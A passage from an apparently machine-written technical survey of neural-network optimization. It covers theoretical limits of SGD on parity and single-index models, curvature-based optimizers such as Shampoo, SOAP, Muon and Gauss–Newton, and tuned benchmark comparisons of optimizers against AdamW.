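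Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved a version for gradient descent with random noise instead of worst-case errors. They considered networks of polynomial size, trained with full gradients for fewer than 2ⁿᐟ¹⁰ steps, with Gaussian noise of variance at least 2⁻ⁿᐟ¹⁰ in each update. For large enough n, such training can't beat chance on parity by more than 2⁻ⁿᐟ¹⁰. The noise can be so small that Gaussian elimination could round it away if the same amount were added to the labels. They also showed that gradient descent can learn a hidden subset of k bits in polynomial time only if k stays constant as n grows.

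### Networks built to imitate other algorithms

SGD with small batches can avoid these limits, because a gradient from one example retains details that averaging over many examples removes. Abbe and Sandon used this to prove that SGD with one example per step can learn anything that any polynomial-time algorithm can learn from examples, including parity, with almost the same accuracy. This requires a network of polynomial size with special starting weights, which depend on the algorithm to be imitated but not on the function to be learned.

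The network contains a circuit that carries out the other algorithm, and SGD writes the data into its memory. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple version of the writing step. Suppose the network computes 1 − w·Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the quantity to record and w starts at 0. The network initially outputs 1 for every input, so under the squared loss only examples labelled 0 contribute to the gradient. After one step with a learning rate of 1, w equals the batch average of Φ(x), with examples labelled 1 counting as zero. The rest of the network can then read w and set up the next step.

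They also worked out when this is possible for larger batches. Suppose each step uses b new examples and each gradient entry is rounded to a multiple of ρ. If bρ is below 1/8, SGD on a suitable network can imitate any learner that uses examples. If bρ² is large compared with log n, SGD can do no more than statistical queries can.

These conditions determine whether a rounded batch average still carries information about individual examples. An average of b zeros and ones is a multiple of 1/b, so sufficiently fine rounding preserves the exact count. The network can recover a complete example by counting how many examples in the batch start with a given string of bits, and extending the string until only one matches. When the batch is large and the rounding coarse, the batch average differs from the population average by less than the rounding error, and this information is lost. With ρ = 1/256,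 imitation works for batches of fewer than 32 examples and becomes impossible somewhere above 65,536. Abbe and colleagues don't settle what happens in between. Imitation doesn't require randomness, since full-batch gradient descent can also imitate any learner if its precision is finer than 1/(8m), where m is the number of training examples.

This construction matters for theory, because it means that any proof that SGD can't learn an efficiently learnable function has to restrict the network, its starting weights, the batch size or the precision. Abbe and colleagues write that it "doesn't look anything like deep learning in current practice", and it isn't a practical way to train networks. Someone who could build such a network would already have the other algorithm, or at least a procedure for searching through algorithms, and could run it directly with much less computation.

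*Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) proves that ordinary two-layer networks trained by unmodified SGD, with one example per step, do not efficiently learn a rapidly oscillating sine wave along an unknown direction in d dimensions. This target behaves like a continuous version of parity, and other methods can learn it efficiently. The proof assumes standard random starting weights and a loss that rewards correlation with the target. For large d, the loss barely changes during the first exp(d¹ᐟ³) steps, even if the hidden units compute sines themselves, so that a single unit could match the target. The useful part of the gradient is so small compared with the noise from individual examples that the weights follow something close to a random walk.

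### The information exponent

For a much larger group of functions, gradient descent succeeds but seems to need far more data than other methods. The standard setting is the single-index model, in which the label depends on one direction in the input. The input x is a list of d independent Gaussian numbers, and the label is y = σ(z), where z = θ·x and θ is an unknown unit vector, which is the difficult part to find.

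The difficulty depends on the shape of σ. We can write σ as a constant plus multiples of the Hermite polynomials z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on, which are uncorrelated when z is Gaussian. The information exponent k is the lowest degree above zero with a nonzero coefficient. It is 1 for max(0, z), 2 for z² and 3 for z³ − 3z.

A random starting direction has a cosine of about 1/√d with θ, and near the start the average gradient's pull towards θ is proportional to the (k − 1)th power of that cosine. With d = 1,000 and k = 3, the cosine is about 0.03 and the pull is a thousandth of its size near θ, but the noise is just as large. Distinguishing the pull from the noise takes about a million examples. *Survey on Algorithms for multi-index models* (Bruna and Hsu, 2025) calls this nearly flat starting region the "mediocrity zone".

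SGD that uses each example once generally needs on the order of dᵏ⁻¹ examples when k is above 2, as *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) summarises. Earlier lower bounds of this order applied to simplified versions of SGD, such as those with weights confined to a sphere or very small learning rates. Barzilai and Shamir proved a lower bound of this order for standard SGD, again with the correlation loss.

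But other methods can find θ from much less data. For example, if y = z³ − 3z, the examples with labels above 2 are exactly those with z above 2, because z³ − 3z − 2 = (z − 2)(z + 1)². These are about 2.3% of the total, and averaging their inputs gives an estimate of θ's direction. With d = 1,000, about 44,000 examples leave 1,000 to average, and their average has a cosine similarity of about 0.92 with θ.

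Selecting large labels amounts to replacing y with 1 if it is above 2 and with 0 otherwise, which lowers the information exponent from 3 to 1. The generative exponent is the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can achieve. For polynomials, it is 2 if the polynomial is even and 1 otherwise. The table gives the number of examples needed, ignoring constants and logarithms.

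| Target | Information exponent | Generative exponent | SGD, each example used once | Best efficient methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(0, z) | 1 | 1 | d | d |
| z² | 2 | 2 | d | d |
| z³ − 3z | 3 | 1 | d² | d |
| z²exp(−z²) | 4 | 4 | d³ | d² |

The function in the last row is unusual. For every label, the mean of z² among the inputs with that label is exactly 1, the same as in the whole population, so transforming the labels reveals nothing at degree 2. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) describes functions with generative exponents above 2 as extremely fine-tuned.

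### Using the same data twice

Ordinary SGD doesn't transform its labels. Under the squared loss, the label enters the gradient only as a multiplying factor, which *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) identifies as the main obstacle for plain SGD when the information exponent is above 2. Many theorists therefore thought the information exponent limited gradient descent itself.

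Dandi and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, proved that using each batch twice lets gradient descent pick up directions that the information exponent had seemed to rule out, though symmetric functions remained difficult. The first step on an example changes the network's output for that example by an amount that depends on the label y. In the second step, the gradient multiplies y by a quantity that already contains y, which produces a term in y². Squaring the label lowers the information exponent of z³ − 3z from 3 to 2. On some targets, gradient descent with reused batches outperforms SGD that uses a larger number of examples once each. Lee and colleagues showed in the same year that with reused batches, a two-layer network can learn any polynomial of one direction from on the order of d examples, up to logarithmic factors.

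The learning rate also matters, because the y² term is proportional to it. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) finds that, for a class of gradient-based algorithms, the exponent that determines how much data they need changes abruptly with the learning rate. It is the generative exponent when the learning rate is large enough and the information exponent when it is smaller. Theorists who assumed tiny learning rates to simplify their proofs therefore ruled out one way around the limit.

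*Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) extends the positive results to targets that depend on several directions. It assumes that the target has a generative exponent of 2 and that a single transformation of the labels can reveal all the directions at once. Under these conditions, gradient descent on a neural network learns the target from close to the minimum number of examples that any method would need.

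## Updates that use curvature, and how fast an ideal one would be

Newton's method uses the curvature of the loss to take much better steps than gradient descent, but practical optimizers for large networks can only approximate it. A 2025 experiment measured how much is lost by approximating. Small language models trained with a nearly exact curvature step reached the same loss in about a fifth as many steps as with the best practical method, but this required very large batches and much more computation per step.

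### Preconditioning

A preconditioned update multiplies the gradient g by a matrix P before taking the step:

w ← w − ηPg

Plain gradient descent uses the identity matrix for P, Newton's method uses the inverse of the Hessian, and Adam uses a diagonal matrix with entries 1/(√v̂ + ε). A diagonal matrix can only rescale each weight separately, which doesn't help when a valley runs diagonally. For example, rotating the quadratic ½(x² + 100y²) by 45 degrees gives it the Hessian [[50.5, 49.5], [49.5, 50.5]]. Both weights now have the same curvature, so the best diagonal P scales them equally and the condition number stays at 100.

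A full P would fix this, but for a single 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix it would have 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries.

### Shampoo

Gupta, Koren and Singer (2018), in *Shampoo*, replaced the full matrix with two small ones. For a layer with an m × n weight matrix W and gradient G, each step computes

L ← L + GGᵀ

R ← R + GᵀG

W ← W − η L⁻¹ᐟ⁴ G R⁻¹ᐟ⁴

The m × m matrix L accumulates statistics on how the rows of the gradient vary together, and the n × n matrix R does the same for the columns. The negative powers of L and R shrink the step in directions where past gradients were large and stretch it where they were small. Multiplying G on both sides is equivalent to multiplying the flattened gradient by one mn × mn matrix of a restricted form, called a Kronecker product.

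Shampoo stores m² + n² numbers instead of m²n². For the layer above, that is 33.6 million, or two per weight. Computing the matrix powers takes on the order of m³ + n³ operations, compared with m³n³ for the full matrix. This is still a lot of computation, so implementations usually recompute the powers only every few steps.

*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes other changes that made Shampoo practical. Moving averages replace the sums, so old gradients count for less over time. Blocking splits a large weight matrix into pieces, each with its own small preconditioners. Grafting keeps the direction of Shampoo's update but gives it the size of another optimizer's, such as Adam's. Later work also found that exponents of −1/2 do better than −1/4.

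### SOAP

*SOAP* (Vyas, Morwani and colleagues, 2024) starts from the result that an idealised form of Shampoo with exponents of −1/2 is equivalent to running Adafactor in rotated coordinates. Adafactor is a version of Adam that saves memory by keeping only row and column totals of the squared gradients. The rotated axes are the eigenvectors of L and R, and in these coordinates each eigenvalue of L is the average squared gradient in one row. This suggests that Shampoo is already a rough form of Adam in better coordinates, so SOAP runs Adam itself there.

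Let the columns of A and B be the eigenvectors of L and R. SOAP keeps moving averages of GGᵀ and GᵀG for L and R, and an ordinary momentum average M. Each step then rotates the gradient and the momentum, applies Adam's division, and rotates the result back:

G′ = AᵀGB, M′ = AᵀMB

V ← β₂V + (1 − β₂)G′², with each entry squared separately

W ← W − η A(M′/√(V + ε))Bᵀ

Recomputing A and B takes the most computation, and Vyas and colleagues did it every 10 steps in their main experiments. Between recomputations, Shampoo's scaling stays fixed, while SOAP still updates V at every step and only its axes go out of date. When they recomputed A and B less often, SOAP's results worsened more slowly than Shampoo's.

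SOAP uses a lot of memory. For a square layer, it stores six numbers per weight, in the matrices L, R, M, V, A and B, compared with two for AdamW. Some dimensions in a language model, such as the vocabulary, are too large for this, so SOAP skips the rotation on that side. With no rotation on either side, SOAP is the same as Adam.

### Muon

Muon needs only the momentum matrix, one number per weight. Every matrix has a singular value decomposition M = USVᵀ, in which the columns of U and V are perpendicular unit vectors and S is a diagonal matrix of non-negative numbers, the singular values. Each singular value measures how large M is along one pair of directions, a column of U on the layer's output side and a column of V on its input side. Muon sets every nonzero singular value to 1:

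M ← μM + G

W ← W − η UVᵀ

An exact decomposition at every step would be slow, so Muon approximates UVᵀ with the Newton–Schulz iteration. This divides M by its overall size, so that no singular value exceeds 1, then repeatedly applies a polynomial such as

X ← 2X − 1.5(XXᵀ)X + 0.5(XXᵀ)²X

*Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (Magakyan, Parrilo and Ozdaglar, 2026) explains why this works. The polynomial leaves the singular vectors unchanged and pushes each singular value s towards 1 by replacing it with 2s − 1.5s³ + 0.5s⁵.

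The iteration consists entirely of matrix multiplications, which GPUs do efficiently. With s now standing for the smaller of m and n, *Normalize-Then-Precondition* (2026) reports that each iteration takes on the order of mns operations. Relative to the arithmetic for computing the gradient, the extra arithmetic is roughly the number of iterations times the layer's width, divided by the number of tokens in the batch. Five iterations on layers 768 wide, with 524,288 tokens per batch, add about 0.7%. The percentage increase in time can be larger, particularly when a weight matrix is split across several devices. In *Dion3* (2026), reworking the iteration with better GPU code made the whole optimizer step 1.3 to 2 times faster on one GPU.

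Muon and Shampoo are close relatives. If Shampoo used only the current gradient G = USVᵀ instead of accumulating past ones, then L would be US²Uᵀ and R would be VS²Vᵀ. The update would be

L⁻¹ᐟ⁴ G R⁻¹ᐟ⁴ = (US⁻¹ᐟ²Uᵀ)(USVᵀ)(VS⁻¹ᐟ²Vᵀ) = UVᵀ

which is Muon's update without momentum. *Understanding SOAP from the Perspective of Gradient Whitening* (2025) similarly treats Adam, Shampoo and SOAP as different approximations of one whitening matrix, which would give the gradient the same typical size in every direction.

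### A two-by-two example

Suppose the first gradient for a layer with four weights is [[5.05, 4.95], [4.95, 5.05]]. Its singular value is 10 for the direction that changes all four weights equally and 0.1 for the direction that raises the two diagonal weights and lowers the other two.

| Method | First update, before the learning rate | Strong direction | Weak direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | [[5.05, 4.95], [4.95, 5.05]] | 10 | 0.1 |
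| Adam | [[1, 1], [1, 1]] | 2 | 0 |
| Muon | [[1, 0], [0, 1]] | 1 | 1 |

All four entries are positive, so Adam's first step moves every weight equally, as in the earlier two-weight example, and drops the weak direction. Muon moves equally in both directions, as do SOAP and the original Shampoo, which also give the identity matrix on this first step. Shampoo with exponents of −1/2 would overcorrect and move 100 times further in the weak direction, so it relies on averaging over many batches.

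Newton–Schulz only gets part of the way to the identity here. After normalisation the weak singular value is about 0.01, and five rounds of the polynomial above raise it to 0.31. Many implementations instead use the steeper coefficients 3.4445, −4.7750 and 2.0315. Five rounds then bring both singular values to about 0.70, and adjusting the learning rate can compensate for this common factor.

Whether equal steps are a good idea depends on why the gradient is small in the weak direction. Near a minimum, the gradient is roughly the curvature times the distance. If the weights are equally far from the minimum in both directions, the curvature is 100 times smaller in the weak one, and Newton's method would also take equal steps. If the curvature is the same in both, the weights are 100 times closer to the minimum in the weak direction, and an equal step there is far too long. The weak component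 could also be mostly batch noise, which Muon would amplify.

In language models, moving in the weaker directions does seem to help. Magakyan and colleagues trained models of 77 to 354 million weights with versions of Muon that kept only the strongest directions and set the rest to zero. Keeping 90% of the directions gave results indistinguishable from full Muon's, and keeping half was only slightly worse. Keeping a quarter made training 10–20% less token-efficient, and keeping a tenth made it about 50% less efficient.

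The weakest directions may get harder to amplify in larger models. With the polynomial above, singular values below about 0.003 after normalisation are still below 0.1 after five rounds. Magakyan and colleagues found that typical singular values shrink as models grow. For each tenfold increase in model size, the values fell by a factor of about 1.8 in most layers, but by up to about 9 in some late ones. Magakyan and colleagues suggest using more rounds only in the layers that need them, whereas DeepSeek-V4 was trained with ten rounds in every layer.

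### The Gauss–Newton matrix

None of these optimizers computes second derivatives. The Gauss–Newton method does, but it ignores some of them. Let z be the network's outputs, ℓ(z) the loss as a function of those outputs, and J the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. The gradient is Jᵀ∇ℓ, and differentiating it again with the product rule gives

Hessian = Jᵀ(∇²ℓ)J + Σₐ (∂ℓ/∂zₐ)∇²zₐ

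where a runs over the outputs. The term Jᵀ(∇²ℓ)J is the Gauss–Newton matrix. It contains the curvature of the loss as a function of the outputs, while the sum contains the curvature of the network itself. Dropping the sum amounts to assuming that the outputs change linearly with the weights. The usual losses are convex in the outputs, so the Gauss–Newton matrix never has negative curvature, unlike the Hessian.

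The earlier model f(x; w) = w₁w₂x, with x = 1 and y = 5, shows why this matters. At w = (1, 1), the output is 1, the error is −4 and the loss is 8. The derivatives of the output are (1, 1), so the Gauss–Newton matrix is [[1, 1], [1, 1]]. The network's own curvature is [[0, 1], [1, 0]]. Multiplying this by the error and adding the Gauss–Newton matrix gives the Hessian, [[1, −3], [−3, 1]]. The gradient lies along the diagonal, where the Hessian's curvature is −2. Newton's method therefore steps the wrong way, to (−1, −1), and the loss never falls below 8 along the way. The smallest Gauss–Newton step leads to (3, 3), where the output overshoots to 9, but half that step leads to (2, 2), where the output is 4 and the loss is 0.5.

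*Error whitening* (2026) argues that Gauss–Newton works out the Newton step for the network's outputs, in which the loss is convex, and then finds the weight change that comes closest to producing that step. This would make the method more than a convenient approximation to the Hessian, and would explain why it has repeatedly outperformed Newton's method on neural networks.

Shampoo uses only gradients, but it can also be seen as approximating the Gauss–Newton matrix. With log-probability losses, the average of ggᵀ over examples, where g is the gradient for one example, equals that matrix if the labels follow the network's own predicted probabilities. *Second-Order Muon Done Right* (Che, 2026) bounds the error when they don't, for one factor of a layer's curvature, by the distance between the predicted and true probabilities. The approximation should therefore improve as the network fits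 the data, although dividing by the curvature in directions where it is almost zero can still magnify small errors.

### The critical batch size

How much a better update can help depends on the batch size. Roughly, training takes S steps with exact gradients, plus enough steps to average out the noise over E tokens. With batches of B tokens, the total is S + E/B steps. When B is small, E/B dominates, and doubling the batch nearly halves the number of steps. Once S dominates, increasing the batch further wastes tokens. The change happens around B = E/S, which is called the critical batch size.

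The table uses an invented E of 1 billion tokens and compares an ordinary method with one whose updates are ten times better.

| Tokens per batch | Steps if S = 1,000 | Steps if S = 100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 11,000 | 10,100 | 1.1 |
| 1 million | 2,000 | 1,100 | 1.8 |
| 10 million | 1,100 | 200 | 5.5 |
| 100 million | 1,010 | 110 | 9.2 |

The better method has a critical batch size of 10 million tokens instead of 1 million. With the largest batches, it needs about a ninth as many steps as the other method, and with the smallest it needs almost as many. It processes 11 billion tokens in total with batches of 100 million tokens, compared with 1.01 billion at the smallest batch size. The method therefore allows training to finish in fewer consecutive steps by using more data and hardware.

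### How many steps an ideal update needs

Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025), in *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, tested the full Gauss–Newton method on language models with 45 and 150 million weights. They found the update without ever forming the matrix:

1. They replaced the network with its linear approximation around the current weights.
2. They replaced the loss on that linear network with its quadratic approximation. The lowest point of this quadratic is exactly where the Gauss–Newton step leads.
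3. They searched for that point by running Muon on the quadratic for many small batches.
4. They tried several fractions of the resulting step on the real loss and kept the best one.

The gradients in the third stage involve multiplying the Gauss–Newton matrix by a vector, which takes only one more forward pass than ordinary backpropagation.

The main test measured how many updates the 150-million-weight model needed to reach a validation loss of 3.25. Every run started from a checkpoint after a short AdamW warm-up. The team used batches well above each method's critical batch size, so that even larger ones would hardly have reduced the number of steps. The last column below is the number of steps times the batch size.

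| Method | Tokens per batch | Steps to loss 3.25 | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Gauss–Newton | 240 million | 54 | 13 billion |
| Layerwise Gauss–Newton | 120 million | 78 | 9 billion |
| SOAP | 240 million | 292 | 70 billion |
| Muon | 40 million | About 860 | About 35 billion |

Full Gauss–Newton needed 5.4 times fewer steps than SOAP and 16 times fewer than Muon. The layerwise version computes a separate update for each layer while treating the others as fixed, so it ignores how changes in different layers interact. It still needed 3.7 times fewer steps than SOAP. This is encouraging for methods that use less compute, such as Shampoo, SOAP and Muon, because they also treat each weight matrix separately. In principle, they could get most of the gain from better estimates of the curvature within layers.

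Another variant linearised the network but kept the exact loss function instead of a quadratic approximation. Training speed was similar, so the loss function's higher-order terms apparently matter little for speed.

Gauss–Newton's advantage disappeared at ordinary batch sizes. When Abreu and colleagues trained the same model on a fixed 3 billion tokens, Gauss–Newton and SOAP performed similarly up to batches of 4 million tokens. At 120 million tokens per batch, Gauss–Newton reached a loss of 3.45 in 20 updates, while AdamW ended above 4.4. But AdamW reached 3.4 on the same data with batches of 1.2 million tokens. In a separate test with a target loss of 3.4, AdamW stopped gaining much from larger batches at around 4 million tokens, and SOAP and Muon at around 12 million, while Gauss–Newton was still gaining at 40 million.

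The method also can't be expected to get more out of the data than small-batch Muon, because it finds each of its steps by running Muon on an approximation of the loss, with one Muon step per small batch. Abreu and colleagues therefore treat the result of running Muon on the real loss, with the same batches, as the best their method could achieve. A better inner optimizer would raise this limit, but that optimizer could also be used directly on the real loss.

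Each counted step also required a great deal of computation. One update with a 240-million-token batch involved about 1,800 Muon steps, one after another, each on a small batch of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens. The run's 54 updates took nearly 100,000 Muon steps and 15 to 30 days. The team describes its implementation as roughly 1.5 times slower than standard training, but the running times it lists for the 3-billion-token experiments imply about 15 times as many GPU-hours.

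The experiment shows that training could use far fewer sequential updates if someone finds a fast or highly parallel way to compute them. It shows no saving in data or total computation compared with ordinary small-batch training. The 54 steps are not a proven minimum. Abreu and colleagues suspect that they didn't find the exact Gauss–Newton step each time and that a more precise one could do better. They also tested no model with more than 150 million weights, and they tuned Gauss–Newton by hand because full searches required too much computation.

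### When plain SGD is almost enough

If curvature matters most for large batches, simple methods should do well with tiny ones. Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, using batches as small as one sequence. They trained a 30-million-weight model on 600 million tokens with SGD, Adam, Adafactor and Muon, and tuned each method's settings at every batch size. All four did best with the smallest batches, where their losses were similar, and the gaps between them widened as the batches grew.

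One explanation for why momentum and curvature help more with large batches is that larger batches leave fewer steps for the same amount of data, so each step must be longer. A long step depends on predicting the loss far from the current weights, which simple optimizers do badly. Small batches allow shorter steps, which don't overshoot the steep sides of a valley, so there is less oscillation for momentum to cancel.

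Earlier studies had found that small batches worked poorly with Adam. Marek and colleagues attribute this to β₂, which controls how far back Adam's running average of squared gradients reaches. If β₂ stays the same when batches shrink, the average covers far fewer tokens. They kept the number of tokens constant by raising β₂ to the power of the new batch size divided by the old one, so 0.95 for batches of 512 sequences becomes 0.9999 for batches of one.

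In a model with 1.3 billion weights, plain SGD without momentum and with one sequence per batch matched AdamW with 512 sequences per batch. That comparison somewhat favours SGD, because the team tried four learning rates for SGD but used published default settings for AdamW. In a model with 124 million weights, they tuned the learning rate for both, and SGD did slightly worse. Adam with one sequence per batch matched or outperformed the AdamW baseline at both sizes. So SGD comes close to Adam in this setting, but the evidence doesn't show that it is as good.

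Training with such tiny batches isn't practical for the largest models. The 30-million-weight model, with 512 tokens per sequence, needed about 1.2 million consecutive steps at a batch size of one, compared with about 290 at 4,096. Tiny batches also leave GPUs idle while data arrives from memory. Marek and colleagues recommend the smallest batch that keeps the hardware fully busy, which on a large cluster can still be many millions of tokens.

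Curvature corrections can hurt when batches are small. Dividing by a curvature of 0.01 multiplies both the useful gradient and the noise by 100. Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, proved that this can change which of two methods is better. For any sufficiently large amount of data, there is a noisy two-variable quadratic on which SGD outperforms Newton's method with one example per batch but does worse when a single batch contains all the data. This holds even when each method uses its best possible learning rate and momentum.

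They found a similar reversal in language models trained on 1.7 billion tokens, after tuning each optimizer separately at each batch size. SOAP had the lowest loss at batch sizes from 128,000 to 1 million tokens. At 2 million tokens, Shampoo had the lowest loss and SOAP came third, with a loss 0.021 higher. A speed-up measured at one batch size may therefore not hold at another.

Dang and colleagues also traced part of the extra loss from large batches to a few directions. They took checkpoints from a Muon run with 128,000 tokens per batch and continued training with 2 million, which raised the loss. They then kept the small-batch updates only in the 768 sharpest of about 85 million directions, as measured by a preconditioned Gauss–Newton matrix. For checkpoints from the first 9,000 steps, this removed 35% to 59.5% of the extra loss over the next 134 million tokens, whereas doing the same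 in 768 random directions changed it by at most 3%. The effect disappeared late in training, when the learning rate was falling.

### Cheaper corrections

The Gauss–Newton result helped motivate *The Newton-Muon Optimizer* (Du and Su, 2026), which looks for a curvature correction that needs almost no extra computation. Du and Su approximate a layer's curvature as the product of two parts, one that depends on the layer's inputs and one that depends on how its outputs affect the loss. If the weights are, on average, equally far from the optimum in all directions, orthonormalising the gradient corrects for the output part without having to measure it. This is the favourable case in the two-by-two example. But Muon doesn't correct for the input part, and Du and Su observed that real inputs vary much more in some directions than in others.

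The resulting optimizer, Newton–Muon, multiplies the gradient by (ZZᵀ)⁻¹ before orthonormalising it, where the columns of Z are the layer's inputs. It recomputes this inverse only occasionally, so the average step takes just 1.8% longer. On an early configuration of a popular speed contest for training small language models, it matched Muon's final loss in 6% fewer steps and about 4% less time.

Che's Go-Muon corrects for both parts using moderate powers of measured input and output statistics, which it updates every four steps. With three random seeds, it lowered the average training loss by 0.38% relative to Muon on one small character-level dataset and by 3.71% on another. On addition with a prime modulus, it reached 99% accuracy on unseen sums much faster than Muon, taking 290 updates instead of 2,320 for one modulus and 220 instead of 4,520 for another. However, Che ran only one seed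 per modulus, and tasks like this can behave very differently from language modelling.

The 6% saving is much smaller than the 3.7-fold gain from layerwise Gauss–Newton, but the two results come from very different batch sizes. Even full Gauss–Newton had no clear advantage over SOAP with batches of up to 4 million tokens. Comparing Newton–Muon with Muon at batches of 40 million tokens or more would better test how much of the gap can be closed by a correction that takes so little compute.

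## Tuned comparisons of optimizers and evidence from large training runs

Papers that introduce a new optimizer often report that it trains language models twice as fast as AdamW. When researchers tune AdamW as carefully as the new optimizer, the speed-up in tokens or compute usually falls to between 1.1 and 1.4 times for models of about a billion weights. Several companies now use Muon for their largest models, but a finished model doesn't show how much worse AdamW would have done.

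### AlgoPerf

*Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) introduced the AlgoPerf benchmark to compare training methods on equal terms. Entrants submit a training algorithm, and the organisers time how long it takes to reach each task's validation target on fixed hardware. The current version has nine tasks, including speech recognition, translation and predicting the properties of molecules. Entrants may choose a batch size for each task, but the rest of the algorithm must be the same for all nine.

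The benchmark also limits tuning. Under its external-tuning rules, entrants specify one range of settings for all tasks. The organisers try several draws from this range and count the best run on each task. Under the self-tuning rules, entrants must use a single configuration for every task. They get 1.5 times as long to reach each target, but this includes any time spent trying out settings.

The overall score depends on reliability as well as speed, since a method scores zero on any task where it misses the target. A method that was the fastest on six of the nine tasks and missed the target on the other three would score 0.67 out of 1.

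*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025) analyses about 4,000 training runs from the first competition. A distributed version of Shampoo won under external tuning. Across eight tasks, it trained about 28% faster on average than the baseline, NAdamW, which is AdamW with Nesterov momentum. That figure is based on wall-clock time, so it includes the extra computation in each Shampoo step. Under self-tuning, Schedule-Free AdamW was the only entry to beat the baseline, by about 8%. It averages the weights during training instead of following a learning-rate schedule.

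The 2026 results from Kasimbeg and colleagues cover 13 self-tuning entries, and Shampoo was not among them. An updated Schedule-Free AdamW came first, although it reached the target on only six of the nine tasks. The runner-up was nominally AdEMAMix, which adds a second, much slower running average of the gradients to AdamW. But the entrants phased in the slow average over 500,000 steps, so it had almost no effect, and the entry was effectively a well-tuned AdamW. An entry that did make use of the slow average ranked lower.

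Muon came sixth. When the team made every target easier by the same percentage, Muon moved up the ranking, and it rose to first once the targets were 12% easier. With one configuration for all tasks, it apparently got close to many targets quickly but then failed to reach them. The self-tuning results don't show how Muon would do with settings chosen for each task, which is how companies train large language models.

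### Three ways to get a misleading speed-up

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026) tested eleven optimizers on language models with 130 million to 1.2 billion weights. The papers that introduced these and similar methods had reported that SOAP was 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, Muon and several others were twice as fast, and one relative of Muon was three times as fast.

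The team first looked at the baseline, AdamW. Many of those papers trained it with a recipe from GPT-3, a 2020 language model, with a peak learning rate of 0.0006. For a model with 100 million weights, changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast, as large a gain as many of the papers claimed. In the team's own search at a similar model size, the best learning rate for AdamW was 0.008, about 13 times GPT-3's.

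Giving every optimizer the same settings makes a comparison unfair, because the best settings differ between optimizers. The best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW, 0.5 for Kron (another optimizer that preconditions with matrices) and 0.6 for Lion, which uses only the signs of its averaged gradients. A comparison with weight decay fixed at 0.1 would favour AdamW. Settings can matter more than the choice of method. Doubling SOAP's learning rate from its best value erased much of its lead over MARS, a version of AdamW that reduces the noise in its gradient estimates.

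Comparing loss curves before training ends can also be misleading. Many optimizers lower the loss quickly at first and then level off, and the curves of two optimizers can cross several times as the learning rate falls. Wen and colleagues therefore compared only finished runs.

To tune each method, they started from settings close to those its inventors had published. They changed one setting at a time, kept the change if it lowered the validation loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change helped. In one AdamW search, a longer warmup lowered the loss from 3.298 to 3.282, and halving the batch size lowered it to 3.263. They ran full searches for six combinations of model size and data, and for six larger combinations they searched only the settings whose best values had changed with scale. For the 1.2-billion-weight models, they predicted the settings from a curve fitted to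 the earlier results. A full search for AdamW at that size confirmed that the predicted settings came within 0.003 of the best loss.

### How the gain changed with model size

Researchers usually give the amount of training data relative to the Chinchilla ratio of about 20 tokens per weight, which a 2022 study found to be the best use of a fixed amount of compute. Wen and colleagues trained on one, two, four and eight times this ratio. For their largest model, eight times the ratio was 193 billion tokens.

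They calculated speed-ups by fitting a curve to AdamW's final loss at different amounts of data, then using the curve to estimate how many tokens AdamW would need to match another method's loss. If AdamW needs 14 billion tokens to reach a loss that Muon reaches with 10 billion, Muon's speed-up is 1.4.

No method achieved a speed-up of more than 1.4 times. Muon, SOAP and Kron, which precondition gradients with matrices, did best, with speed-ups of about 1.3 times for models of up to 520 million weights. Methods that treat each weight separately had average speed-ups below 1.2 times. Muon led at up to four times the Chinchilla ratio of training data to model size, but SOAP and Kron overtook it with more data.

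As models grew, the best speed-up fell from 1.4 times at 130 million weights to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. At the larger size, NAdamW did about as well as Muon and SOAP, so a small change to AdamW's momentum gave about the same benefit as preconditioning with matrices. Muon and NAdamW did not improve the average score on ten language tasks, which was 67.15 for AdamW, 66.98 for Muon and 66.70 for NAdamW. Extrapolating from 16 runs, the team predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW for a model with 7 billion weights at the Chinchilla ratio.

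### A different ranking

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi also tuned their methods extensively in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), training about 2,900 models, but got a different ranking. For a model with 720 million weights, AdEMAMix and MARS did best by a clear margin. SOAP outperformed AdamW in runs up to about the Chinchilla ratio but fell behind in longer ones.

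Part of the disagreement arises because Wen and colleagues didn't test AdEMAMix. They attribute most of the rest to batch size. Semenov and colleagues' most thoroughly tuned experiments used batches of about 16,000 or 131,000 tokens, whereas theirs used at least 400,000. Small batches give noisy gradients, so methods that average out noise should do best there. Matrix methods need less noisy gradients, and their advantage also grew with batch size in the curvature experiments described earlier.

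This explanation fits AdEMAMix better than MARS. Semenov and colleagues found that MARS did poorly with their smallest batches and improved as the batches grew. It ranked second with 262,000 tokens per batch and again in the 720-million-weight runs, which used about 1 million. Noise in small batches therefore can't be why MARS beat Muon there.

The learning rates are a more plausible reason. For the larger models, Semenov and colleagues used rates of 0.001 to 0.002, mostly carried over from smaller models. Wen and colleagues found that 0.004 to 0.008 worked better for a model with 520 million weights, and they also tuned the learning rate of Muon's embedding layer separately. Neither team tested the other's settings, so this is a guess.

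### Scaling the settings with width

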